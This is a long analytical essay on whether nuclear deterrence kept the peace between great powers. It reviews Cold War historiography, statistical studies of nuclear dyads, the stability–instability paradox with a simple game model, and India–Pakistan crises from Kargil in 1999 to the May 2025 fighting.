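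Both sides can find support in the Korean War. North Korea attacked in 1950, with at least Stalin's acquiescence, despite a vast American lead in atomic weapons. A defender of Waltz can reply that the United States had called Korea a peripheral interest, so the attack did not defy an American threat. That argument explains American restraint during the war less easily. American leaders said repeatedly that they were keeping the war limited to avoid fighting the Soviet Union, which still had few bombs. Mueller thinks they would have worried about such a war even if the Soviet Union had none.

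President Truman believed that his nuclear threat had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, and President Eisenhower believed that his had made China negotiate seriously over Korea in 1953. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, later re-examined both episodes and concluded that neither threat had been communicated well. The Iranian government's manoeuvres mattered more in 1946, and Stalin's death mattered more in 1953.

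Mueller cites similar findings about later crises. Morton Halperin attributed the outcome in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 mainly to American air and naval superiority. Richard Betts thought that the conventional forces in the American alert during the 1973 Middle East war would have been enough by themselves. When Soviet and Chinese troops clashed in 1969, according to the historian Roy Medvedev, Moscow feared a war with a poorly armed country that had an enormous population. Mueller chose these judgments to support his thesis, and not every scholar agreed. Marc Trachtenberg, for example, argued that the Soviet Union never put its forces on official alert during the Cuban missile crisis because it feared provoking an American first strike.

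After 1962 the superpowers had no comparable confrontation for at least the quarter-century that Mueller could observe. Bundy found no open nuclear threat by any government in that period. Jervis would expect this because both sides acquired secure retaliatory forces in those years, and Mueller would expect it because the powers became more content and less hostile. Mueller adds that accurate multiple-warhead missiles later made each side's land-based missiles more vulnerable, which should have made the peace more fragile, but the calm continued. This is a good argument against the view that peace depends on small changes in the nuclear balance, but it does little to weaken Waltz's view that a few surviving warheads were enough to deter an attack, since both sides kept missile submarines at sea.

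Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan studied how the United States used and threatened force after 1945 and found no evidence that the strategic balance with the Soviet Union influenced the outcomes. Mueller takes this as a sign that nuclear weapons were irrelevant, but it also fits Jervis's account. Jervis had predicted that a lead in warheads would not matter because retaliation would be so terrible. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* illustrates his point with the example of 1962, when the United States had eleven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject recent claims that the United States needs a larger or technically better arsenal to coerce nuclear-armed rivals.

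Some critics of deterrence apply a cruder test by listing wars in which someone attacked a nuclear power. Steven Pinker, for example, cites Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Lawrence Freedman objects in Engelsberg Ideas that Britain had not tried to deter Argentina, whose rulers did not expect any military response. He thinks the useful question is whether nuclear weapons kept some wars small or prevented them. He suggests as an example the 2002 confrontation in which India and Pakistan stepped back as they realized where a full-scale war might lead.

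The crises therefore show that leaders could be very cautious without facing assured nuclear destruction, but not that this caution would have lasted another forty years. Fear of a war like the Second World War restrains only leaders who believe the war they are considering could grow that large, and the leaders of 1914 and 1939 did not believe this. Mueller replies that the Korean War had taught both superpowers how easily a war could escalate. But that lesson could have faded, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons was a constant reminder of the danger. Mueller accepts that nuclear weapons may have strengthened the peace, but denies that they were necessary for it.

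### Bipolarity, alliances, trade, democracy and borders

Waltz also attributed the peace to bipolarity, the dominance of two powers, which he thought did not depend on nuclear weapons. In a bipolar world, each power has only one serious rival to watch, and neither needs allies to survive. A quarrel among small allies is therefore less likely to drag the great powers into war the way one did in 1914. Waltz held that the United States and the Soviet Union would have been far more powerful than any other country even without nuclear weapons. Bipolarity may have helped keep the peace during the Cold War, but it cannot explain why great-power war did not return in the decades after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

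The effect of alliances is difficult to separate from that of deterrence because the American promise to defend Western Europe came to depend partly on nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks the alliances came from the experience of the Second World War. A government guided only by nuclear strategy would have been reluctant to take on allies that added little to its nuclear defence and could get it into trouble, yet both superpowers took on such allies. NATO also put France, Britain and West Germany on the same side, making allies of several of the pairs of countries most likely to fight.

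Trade and democracy explain the peace inside that group well but the peace between the blocs poorly. The superpowers traded little with each other, and heavy trade before 1914 had not kept Britain and Germany from fighting. Rasler and Thompson (2001), in *Rivalries and the Democratic Peace in the Major Power Subsystem*, studied disputes and wars among the major powers from 1816 to 1992. Pairs of democracies had less conflict and pairs of strategic rivals had more, and rivalry predicted conflict better than democracy did. Pairs of one democracy and one autocracy had more conflict than pairs of the same type. The United States and the Soviet Union were both rivals and a mixed pair, so on this evidence they were among the pairs most likely to fight, and something other than trade or democracy must have held them back.

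A norm against taking territory by force might have helped prevent great-power war by removing one of its oldest motives. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against another state's territorial integrity, and conquests of whole countries have been rare since then. Soviet interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia decided who governed those countries but did not change their borders. The norm may have survived partly because the strongest states were already at peace and preferred the borders they had.

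One counterargument is that the weapons had little to prevent. Conn (2016), in *Have Nuclear Weapons Kept the Peace?*, points out that the United States and Russia had not gone to war with each other before 1945 either. That is true of declared wars, although American troops landed in Russia during its civil war. But before 1945 the two countries were not each other's chief rivals, with armies facing each other across the middle of Germany, so their earlier peace is weak evidence of how they would have behaved after 1945 without nuclear weapons.

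### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald is the best-known advocate of the idea of a nuclear taboo, which she defines as "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, Stacie Goddard divides explanations of non-use into two schools. The normative school holds that governments refrain because they consider using the weapons immoral, while the other holds that they do so out of self-interest, chiefly because they fear retaliation. The normative explanation is most useful where a nuclear power fought an opponent that could not retaliate in kind, as the United States did in Vietnam.

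The taboo explains why no one has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but not why the great powers have not fought, since they could have fought a conventional war without breaking it. A perfectly reliable taboo might even have made such a war more likely, because each side could have attacked without fearing nuclear retaliation. If Waltz is right, peace between the great powers depends on some doubt about whether the taboo would hold.

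There are good reasons to doubt that the taboo against using nuclear weapons would hold. Freedman recalls that the Second World War began with several restraints in place, including rules against chemical weapons, attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Only the rule against chemical weapons survived. Surveys by Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in the United States, Britain, France and Israel found that most people would support nuclear use if it were the most effective option, though support fell when many civilians would die. Freedman concludes that a leader who dismissed the danger of a great-power war because of the taboo would seem alarmingly complacent.

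### Comparing pairs of states

Statistical studies compare many pairs of states to try to avoid relying on a single history. Each observation is one pair of states in one year. Researchers record whether the two states fought or had a lesser dispute, and estimate how the odds of conflict differ when both, one or neither had nuclear weapons.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared all pairs of states by whether one, both or neither had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war were much lower, although smaller disputes were more likely. When only one had them, both wars and smaller disputes were more likely. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reran the analysis with methods they considered more appropriate. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war,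 and that their rate of smaller disputes did not differ significantly either. Pairs with one nuclear state had more small disputes but no more wars. Bell and Miller think the additional disputes occur because states expand their interests after they get nuclear weapons.

The earlier work had implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight. A number like that usually means that the statistical method has broken down. In the standard model the odds of war for a pair with two arsenals are

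odds = e^(a + b),

where a sets the odds for a pair with none and b is the effect of both having the bomb. If the data contain no war between nuclear-armed states, the best-fitting odds for them are zero, and no finite value of b can produce zero. The computer makes b more and more negative until it reaches a stopping rule. A factor of 2.7 million corresponds to a b of about −14.8, but −12 or −18 would fit almost as well. Statisticians call this problem separation. There are methods that keep the estimate finite, but they cannot supply the missing wars.

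The figures in *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) show how few relevant cases there are. The paper's measure of conflict combines the hostility and severity of disputes, and its highest value in these data is 7.

| Pairs of states, 1954–2010 | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average level of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
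| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |

With so few nuclear pair-years, an absence of war would by itself be very weak evidence that the weapons prevented it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 38 interstate wars that Clauset and colleagues count since 1946 set three pairs of states against each other. That makes 114 warring pairs in about 566,000 pair-years, or about one per 5,000. At that rate, the expected number of wars among the nuclear pairs would be about 0.2, and the chance of none would be around 80 percent, even if the weapons had no effect.

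One borderline case can reverse the result. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* states that nuclear-armed states avoided major conventional war with each other for 77 years. But India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, after both had tested nuclear weapons. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war. If Kargil counts as a war, the illustrative calculation makes nuclear pairs more than four times as likely to fight as the average pair. These data also leave out proxy wars. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) finds that nuclear-armed pairs are significantly more likely to engage in proxy conflict.

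The average pair of states is a poor comparison in any case, because most pairs have nothing to fight about and no means of reaching each other. Bailo and Goldsmith give the example of Botswana and Costa Rica, a pair that counts as much in the pooled analysis as India and Pakistan. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no recorded conflict, and these include allies such as Britain and France. Judging from the published averages, five pairs account for more than four-fifths of all the conflict in the group. Whether nuclear weapons prevented war depends on how those few rivals would have behaved without them, which no one can observe.

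### Which states acquire the bomb

Governments build nuclear weapons when they have dangerous enemies, or when they are already great powers with interests all over the world. Such states would probably have had more disputes than others even without the bomb, so simply comparing nuclear with non-nuclear states understates whatever deterrent effect the weapons have. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012) observe in *Conventional Wisdom?* that the path to the bomb is often violent. A state may therefore see less conflict after it gets the weapon merely because that dangerous period has ended, in which case comparing its record before and after would exaggerate the deterrent effect.

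In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and corrected for two possible selection biases. Opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence. Nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but states with weapons programmes were more prone to them. This is close to what Waltz would expect, except that his argument also implies that leaders should be less willing to enter a crisis.

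Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, also considers how states differ. Suh's journal article, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, shows that Bell and Miller's findings depend heavily on including every pair of states and treating the pairs as alike. When Suh handled those differences in other ways, nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to start a dispute and were less likely to be the target of one. This supports deterrence of some kind, but some of the disputes involved only threats or displays of force, so a state that faces fewer border incidents has not necessarily avoided a great war.

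Brookings' *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice* (September 2026) examines whether some American nuclear strategies are associated with more nuclear crises than others. Comparing periods within one country removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. But the United States had nuclear weapons under all of these strategies, so the comparison can help in choosing between strategies but cannot show what would have happened without them. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a government may adopt a new strategy because crises have become frequent.

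### How large the effect could have been

There is no credible estimate of the size of the effect. The factor of 2.7 million is an artifact of the method. Bell and Miller's test had so few relevant cases that it could easily have missed a large effect, so its result is not evidence that the effect is zero. The studies by Beardsley and Asal and by Suh, which deal most directly with differences between states, suggest that opponents of nuclear powers show some restraint. Based on the historical record, nuclear weapons probably made the superpowers more cautious, and more so once retaliation was assured. They probably did little to keep the peace within Western Europe.

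How many wars nuclear weapons prevented depends on how likely war would have been without them. If the chance of a Soviet-American war between 1945 and 1991 would have been 50 percent, and nuclear weapons halved it, they reduced the chance by 25 percentage points. If it would have been only 10 percent, halving it reduced the chance by 5 points. Waltz and Mueller could agree that the weapons halved the risk and still disagree about whether they were essential to the peace.

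Nuclear weapons could deserve some credit even if the risk of a major war without them was one Mueller would call remote. He allows that a reckless leader like Hitler might have taken over a major power, that an unprecedented crisis might have broken out in Central Europe, or that one side might have panicked about losing the arms race. He thinks the weapons would probably have made a major war less likely in such cases, and he describes them as extra insurance against an unlikely calamity. Lowering the chance of another war like the Second World War from 10 percent to 5 would save 2.5 million lives on average, as long as any war that still broke out was no deadlier than that one.

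## The stability–instability paradox

Nuclear weapons may have made the superpowers more cautious about a great war while also making smaller wars look safer. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that the more the hydrogen bomb reduced the likelihood of full-scale war, the more it increased the possibility of limited war and local aggression. American policy at the time was "massive retaliation", the threat to answer even a local attack with nuclear weapons. The threat was hard to believe because no government was likely to risk its own cities over a minor loss.

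Scholars now call this idea the stability–instability paradox, and most credit it to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, revisited Snyder's much-cited 1965 essay in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Snyder wrote that a more stable "strategic" balance of terror means less stability at lower levels of violence, but he presented this as a point that other strategists often made. He then added, "but one could argue precisely the opposite". In the opposite argument, a small conflict can grow into a nuclear war, so leaders who know this have a reason to avoid even small attacks.

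Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known form in 1984. He argued that the safer the two sides are from all-out nuclear war, the less stable the balance between them becomes in smaller conflicts. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he noted that some observers explained Soviet interventions in Africa this way. They thought Moscow could send military aid, allied troops and even its own forces into new areas because the nuclear stalemate protected it. Jervis had serious doubts about the paradox, and a simple game helps show why.

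### A limited attack as a game

Suppose a challenger wants territory that a defender holds, and both have a second-strike capability. The challenger can leave things as they are or make a limited attack. If it attacks, the defender can concede, fight with conventional forces, or escalate by launching a nuclear strike. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

- If the challenger does nothing, both sides get 0.
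- If the defender concedes, the challenger gains 10. The defender loses 20, half of it for the territory and half for looking weak.
- If they fight a conventional war, each pays a cost of 3 and the challenger wins the territory seven times in ten. On average the challenger gains 7 − 3 = 4 and the defender loses 7 + 3 = 10.
- If the war becomes nuclear, each side loses 1,000.

Deliberate escalation is the defender's worst choice, so the challenger can ignore a threat to escalate. If a conventional war is certain to stay conventional, the defender would rather fight than concede, and the challenger attacks because it expects to gain 4.

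The result is different without secure retaliation. Suppose the defender could destroy nearly all the challenger's nuclear weapons in a first strike, so that the defender would lose only 6 by escalating. It would then prefer escalating to fighting, and the challenger, foreseeing this, would not attack. Once its weapons can survive a first strike, the challenger no longer has to fear one, and a limited attack becomes attractive.

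A conventional war might also become nuclear without either side having chosen it. If *q* is the probability of this, the challenger's expected payoff from an attack that the defender resists is

4(1 − q) − 1,000q.

This is positive only when *q* is below 4/1,004, or about 0.4 percent. In general, if the challenger expects to gain *G* from a war that stays conventional and to lose *N* in a nuclear one, attacking has a positive expected payoff only when *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *N*). The defender prefers fighting to conceding only when *q* is below 10/990, or about 1 percent.

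| Chance that fighting ends in nuclear use | Challenger's payoff if the defender fights | Defender's payoff from fighting | Defender's best reply | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −10.0 | Fight | Yes |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | −11.0 | Fight | Yes |
| 0.4% | About 0 | −14.0 | Fight | Breaks even |
| 0.8% | −4.0 | −17.9 | Fight | No |
| 2% | −16.1 | −29.8 | Concede | Yes, because the defender gives way |

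In the last row, attacking becomes worthwhile again. More danger protects the defender at first, but above about 1 percent it frightens the defender into conceding. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* reaches a similar result with a fuller model in which the defender first decides how heavily to arm. In that model, a greater risk of accidental nuclear war always makes conventional war less common, but some wars are avoided because the defender lets the challenger take what it wants. This is most likely when neither side values the territory very highly.

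The game also illustrates how a lower risk of escalation in each war can increase the overall danger of nuclear war. When *q* is 0.8 percent, nobody attacks, so there is no war to escalate. If *q* falls to 0.1 percent, the challenger attacks, and ten such attacks together carry about a 1 percent chance of nuclear use. If the challenger had enough at stake to attack in either case, lowering *q* would reduce the danger.

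### The threat that leaves something to chance

The main objection to the paradox comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A defender who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still threaten a limited fight that neither side can be sure of controlling. In the game, if *q* is 0.5 percent, the defender would still rather fight than concede, so its threat to fight is credible. The challenger would lose about 1 on average, so it is better off not attacking.

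In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis used this argument against the paradox. He wrote that the paradox would be accurate if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other". The strategist Colin Gray had concluded that the United States could not accept the kind of stability that ruled out using its strategic nuclear weapons first. Jervis replied that Soviet leaders might believe they could win a conventional war in Europe and still hold back because it could become nuclear. That danger would exist even if no American first strike could destroy the Soviet missiles. He pointed to the Cuban missile crisis, in which a local Soviet officer had an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes.

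How large the danger is depends partly on how long the fighting lasts. A longer war allows more time for false warnings, misread maps and attacks on communications that a country also needs to control its nuclear weapons. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* assumes that wars between evenly matched sides last longest, and gives the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange as

n / (n + α / [p(1 − p)]),

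where *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *n* is the rate at which accidents turn the fighting nuclear, and α sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. If *n* is 0.03 and α is 1, an evenly matched war has about a 0.7 percent chance of becoming nuclear. If one side would win nine times in ten, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

Fear of escalation can therefore lead a government to use more force to finish quickly. The paper's main example is Hungary in 1956, where 30,000 Soviet troops surrounded Budapest and defeated the revolution in eight days. By contrast, Robert Powell's model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) assumes that more force always adds to the risk, and implies restraint. The Hungarian case is weak evidence for either model, because Soviet leaders had an obvious reason to crush the revolution quickly even if they did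 not expect the West to intervene.

Schelling's argument shows only that the chance of escalation is above zero. To deter an attack, that chance must be high enough that the challenger would do better not to attack. A one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war is a serious danger, but it is too small to deter the challenger in the game.

### What leaders have to believe

A challenger decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of the risk. A leader who puts the chance of nuclear use at 0.1 percent expects to gain 3 from the attack, but if the true chance is 1 percent, the attack's expected value is −6. Kapur (2005) points out in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that the paradox depends on how likely leaders think escalation is, and that their perceptions can change. Similarly, Snyder thought in 1961 that Soviet leaders probably felt they could get away with "a range of minor ventures",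 despite some real chance of retaliation.

In their study of American deterrence, Alexander George and Richard Smoke found that states almost never challenged deterrence unless they believed they could calculate the risks and avoid the unacceptable ones. Jervis cites this as support for Schelling, since the possibility of rapid escalation makes that confidence harder to hold. But the same finding shows how deterrence can fail, because some leaders will overestimate their control over events.

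The paradox is also harder to pin down because "stability" has several meanings. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter published by a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, observes that the term has no common definition. Some strategists use it to mean that neither side can disarm the other with a first strike. Kapur uses it for a low likelihood that a conventional war will become nuclear. The paradox assumes that escalation is unlikely when both sides' weapons can survive a first strike, but Schelling argues that this does not follow. Both superpowers could keep missile submarines safely at sea and still fear that a war in Germany would escalate.

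Max Margulies and Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute, writing just after India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, defend the paradox. They argue that states which choose to fight over lesser interests do not seriously consider using nuclear weapons to secure them. They say this holds as long as each side knows which interests the other considers vital. That is hard for enemies to know in the middle of a war, and Margulies and Sullivan worry that short-range "tactical" nuclear weapons blur the line.

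During the Cold War, NATO tried to keep Soviet leaders from believing that a European war would stay conventional. According to Kapur, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955. The Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its western regions. Later analysts questioned how large this advantage was. Between 1958 and 1962, Nikita Khrushchev used the logic of the paradox to threaten action against Berlin.

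The United States tried to make escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe partly as a trip wire and deployed tactical nuclear weapons that an invading army would either attack or provoke NATO into using. It also planned limited nuclear strikes and built forces that could destroy Soviet nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks calls this kind of policy "optimum instability", because the danger must be high enough to deter aggression but low enough to avoid disaster. In the game, the defender would have to keep *q* between 0.4 and 1 percent, but no real government could measure it that precisely.

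The absence of a Soviet attack is poor evidence for the paradox. Kapur takes it as a sign that these measures worked, but it fits equally well with John Mueller's view that Soviet leaders never wanted to conquer Western Europe.

### Kapur's alternative for South Asia

Most scholars who wrote about India and Pakistan used the paradox to explain why the two countries kept fighting after acquiring nuclear weapons. Kapur noticed that these scholars gave opposite reasons. Šumit Ganguly wrote that fear of nuclear escalation made the small conflicts possible, while Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan argued that small attacks seemed safe because escalation was so unlikely.

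Kapur argues that in Cold War Europe, the country NATO expected to change borders by force also had the stronger conventional forces. In South Asia, the dissatisfied country is the weaker one. Pakistan wants the part of Kashmir that India holds, while India would accept the present dividing line as a permanent border. Pakistan could hold its own near the border for the first few weeks of a war. By Kapur's figures, India would have about 25 divisions to Pakistan's 21 after three weeks and 28 to 21 after six, along with twice as many combat aircraft.

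If both countries were sure that a war would stay conventional, India could respond to any attack with its full strength, and Pakistan would have good reason not to attack. Pakistan can risk a limited attack only if India fears that a full-scale response would lead to nuclear war. The danger of nuclear war also draws in foreign governments, which may press for a better settlement than Pakistan could win alone.

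The result is the same even if the challenger wins only two conventional wars in ten. It then gets 2 − 3 = −1 from a war that stays conventional, so it never gains by attacking if the defender fights. The defender loses only 5 in such a war, so it prefers fighting to conceding until *q* reaches 15/995, about 1.5 percent. Above that level it concedes, and the challenger gains 10.

The limited attack could also set off a nuclear war before the defender responded, and the challenger would gain on average only if the chance of that were below about 1 percent. Kapur's theory therefore depends on two beliefs, that a small attack is unlikely to lead directly to nuclear war and that a full-scale war might well do so.

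Kapur supports this with interviews from 2004. Benazir Bhutto, a former Pakistani prime minister, told him that the country's leaders had concluded India could not start a conventional war because it would turn nuclear. She said this belief may have led, in 1989, to the idea that a low-level uprising in Kashmir could bring the dispute back to the world's attention. Jalil Jilani, a senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, said that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand" and that knowing this had deterred India.

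Indian leaders became more confident in nuclear stability after the Kargil war of 1999. V. P. Malik, a former army chief, told Kapur that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without a nuclear exchange, India could do something similar. India threatened limited attacks of its own, and Pakistan later reduced its support for cross-border violence. This confidence had made India, the defender, bolder, as Kapur's argument implies. He grants that international pressure and India's renewed willingness to discuss Kashmir also contributed to Pakistan's restraint.

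These interviews are direct evidence of what leaders said they had believed, but the leaders were speaking years after the decisions and had reputations to protect. Pakistan had also gone to war over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before it had nuclear weapons. The danger of nuclear war may explain why Pakistan's leaders felt safer attacking in later decades, but it was not the original reason for the attacks.

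### What each version predicts

| | The paradox | Schelling | Kapur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is most likely to make a limited attack? | A dissatisfied state with stronger conventional forces | Leaders who underestimate the danger or have a great deal at stake | A dissatisfied state with weaker conventional forces |
| What does the attacker believe? | The war will almost certainly stay conventional | It can control the risk, perhaps wrongly | A small attack is fairly safe, but full-scale retaliation could lead to nuclear war |
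| What does the defender do? | Fights back with conventional forces or gives way | Replies in a limited way that puts both sides at risk | Avoids full-scale retaliation for fear of nuclear war |
| What happens if leaders come to think escalation is less likely? | More limited attacks | More limited attacks | Fewer limited attacks by the weaker state and bolder replies by the stronger one |

Counting disputes cannot show whether the paradox or Kapur's alternative is right. Rauchhaus's finding that pairs of nuclear states had more small disputes, for instance, would fit both. The timing of crises is a little more informative. If secure retaliatory forces encourage limited attacks, the worst superpower crises should have come late in the Cold War, but as Krepon observes, they came early. Soviet interventions in Africa fit the paradox better, but they were not direct attacks on the United States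 or its main allies.

Evidence about what leaders believed before they attacked is more useful, especially documents from the time. It would support the paradox if a strong state attacked because its leaders thought nuclear war was out of the question, and Kapur's argument if a weak state attacked because it counted on its enemy's fear of nuclear war. The best evidence for Schelling's argument would be a leader who considered a small attack and decided against it for fear of losing control, but lists of wars and disputes leave out attacks that never happened.

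## Limited wars fought under nuclear threat

Nuclear-armed states have rarely fought each other directly. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999, 2019 and 2025. Russia's war on Ukraine differs because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, though three nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain and France, have supplied it with conventional arms. In each conflict, nuclear weapons may have encouraged one side to attack, kept the fighting from growing, or both.

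### The Ussuri River and Kargil

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. Soviet forces used tanks and heavy artillery in a second battle on 15 March, and the two armies clashed again in August, far to the west. About 60 Soviet soldiers died in the March fighting, and estimates of the Chinese dead run from a few dozen to several hundred. Neither government sent in its air force or launched a general offensive.

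The nuclear signals came later, from the Soviet Union, the stronger side. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Soviet forces attacked China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders were so worried that they left Beijing in October, the month border talks opened.

The 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict fits the stability–instability paradox badly, though the Modern War Institute article on the paradox mentions it as an example of nuclear-armed states using force against each other. The paradox assumes that each side could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. China had tested its first bomb only in 1964 and had few means of hitting a Soviet city, so a Soviet first strike might have disarmed it. China's leaders ordered the ambush of Soviet troops anyway, probably to warn Moscow off after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the year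 before. Nuclear weapons probably did not encourage the ambush, though fear of a Soviet strike probably helped bring China to the talks.

The 1999 Kargil conflict is a better example of a limited war fought under nuclear threat. Early that year, less than a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May and spent about two months driving them off with infantry, artillery and air strikes. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people. India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line, although crossing it would have made the intruders easier to cut off. Pakistan claimed the intruders were local militants, but withdrew them under American pressure.

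During the war Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmed, warned that the country would not hesitate to use "any weapon" to defend its territory, according to BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* Bruce Riedel, an American official, revealed years later that intelligence had indicated Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. Pakistani analysts reply that their side knew India's air force would not cross into Pakistan, so Pakistan had no reason to make even an implicit nuclear threat. But Kapur's theory would predict that confidence, since a weaker attacker has to believe that its enemy will hold back. Nuclear weapons probably made Pakistan more willing to attack at Kargil and gave India a reason not to widen the war. The foreign support India won through its restraint was another reason.

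### India's responses from 2001 to 2019

India has answered later attacks with more and more force. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) covers five crises, each of which began with an attack that India blamed on Pakistan or on militants based there. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and the paper describes Pakistan's conduct more favorably than India's.

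| Crisis | Attack that set it off | India's military response | Pakistan's military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament; a later attack in Jammu killed 31 people | Mobilised nearly 800,000 troops but did not attack | Mobilised its own army |
| 2008 | Gunmen killed 174 people in Mumbai | None beyond alerts | Put its forces on alert and moved troops to the border |
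| 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Announced raids across the Line of Control | Denied that the raids had happened |
| 2019 | A suicide bomber killed 44 paramilitaries at Pulwama | Bombed a site in Pakistan proper | Sent aircraft against targets in Indian-held Kashmir |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam | Fired missiles, drones and artillery, and hit air bases | Shot down aircraft and struck targets across India |

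India's responses differed because its estimate of how much force it could use safely changed, not because of how many people the first attack in each crisis killed. The Mumbai attack was by far the deadliest, and India did not retaliate. In 2016 Pakistan denied that India had struck, so it did not have to respond. The United States, which had opposed any use of force in earlier crises, hinted that India was within its rights. An Indian journalist quoted by Yusuf and Zeb thought this encouraged officials who believed in a "new normal".

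In February 2019 India bombed what it called a militant training camp near Balakot, its deepest strike in Pakistan since the 1971 war. India claimed to have killed more than 350 militants, but satellite images showed little damage except to vegetation. Pakistan's leaders believed that the type of aircraft India had sent could carry nuclear weapons, but they waited for daylight to find out what had happened. The next day Pakistani pilots locked on to military targets in Indian-held Kashmir but, as ordered, dropped their weapons about 500 yards away. In the air battle that followed, they shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot. The exchange killed hardly anyone. The day's worst loss came when Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing seven people.

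India then threatened to fire missiles. Ajay Bisaria, its high commissioner in Pakistan at the time, later said Pakistan knew of nine missiles ready for launch. Pakistan released the pilot, and the crisis ended.

Nuclear signals were few and hard to interpret. Pakistan convened its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and a military spokesman said he hoped India knew what that meant. According to an article in South Asian Voices, a Stimson Center publication, India reportedly deployed a nuclear submarine. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state at the time, later wrote in a memoir that an Indian official woke him in the night, afraid that Pakistan was preparing to use nuclear weapons. Bisaria thinks Pompeo exaggerated both the danger and the American role in ending it.

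Nuclear weapons neither motivated nor prevented India's attack on Pakistan in 2019. They had more influence on what each side chose to hit. Pakistan deliberately missed targets that it had locked on to and could have destroyed.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistan-based group behind the Mumbai attack, and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which guarantees Pakistan most of its river water. Pakistan called for an independent investigation. On the night of 6 May India fired missiles and artillery at sites in Pakistani-held Kashmir and in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, and lost several fighter jets. India kept attacking with missiles and drones, hitting air bases deep inside Pakistan. On 10 May Pakistan struck targets across India, and the two sides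 accepted a ceasefire brokered by the United States.

Pakistan's government reported about 50 deaths on its side and India's reported about 25, most of them civilians. India also claims to have killed more than 100 militants. Even if that is true, the fighting killed far fewer people than Kargil, although the weapons reached much further.

The most important limit both sides kept was that neither army crossed the border. Christopher Clary, an American specialist on South Asian security, told the BBC that the danger of nuclear use stays "relatively small and manageable" without major ground combat. An army about to be overrun may feel it has to use its nuclear weapons or lose them, while an air force exchanging missiles at long range is under less of that pressure.

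India came closer to some of Pakistan's other limits. In January 2002 Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India seized a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilised its politics. When an Indian minister suggested scrapping the water treaty later that year, Pakistan reminded India of the economic condition. India suspended the treaty in 2025. Pakistan's National Security Committee replied that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war and respond "across the complete spectrum of National Power", which was the nearest it came to a written nuclear threat.

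Pakistan's government called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May and then cancelled it. The BBC described the announcement as a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability. On 12 May Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

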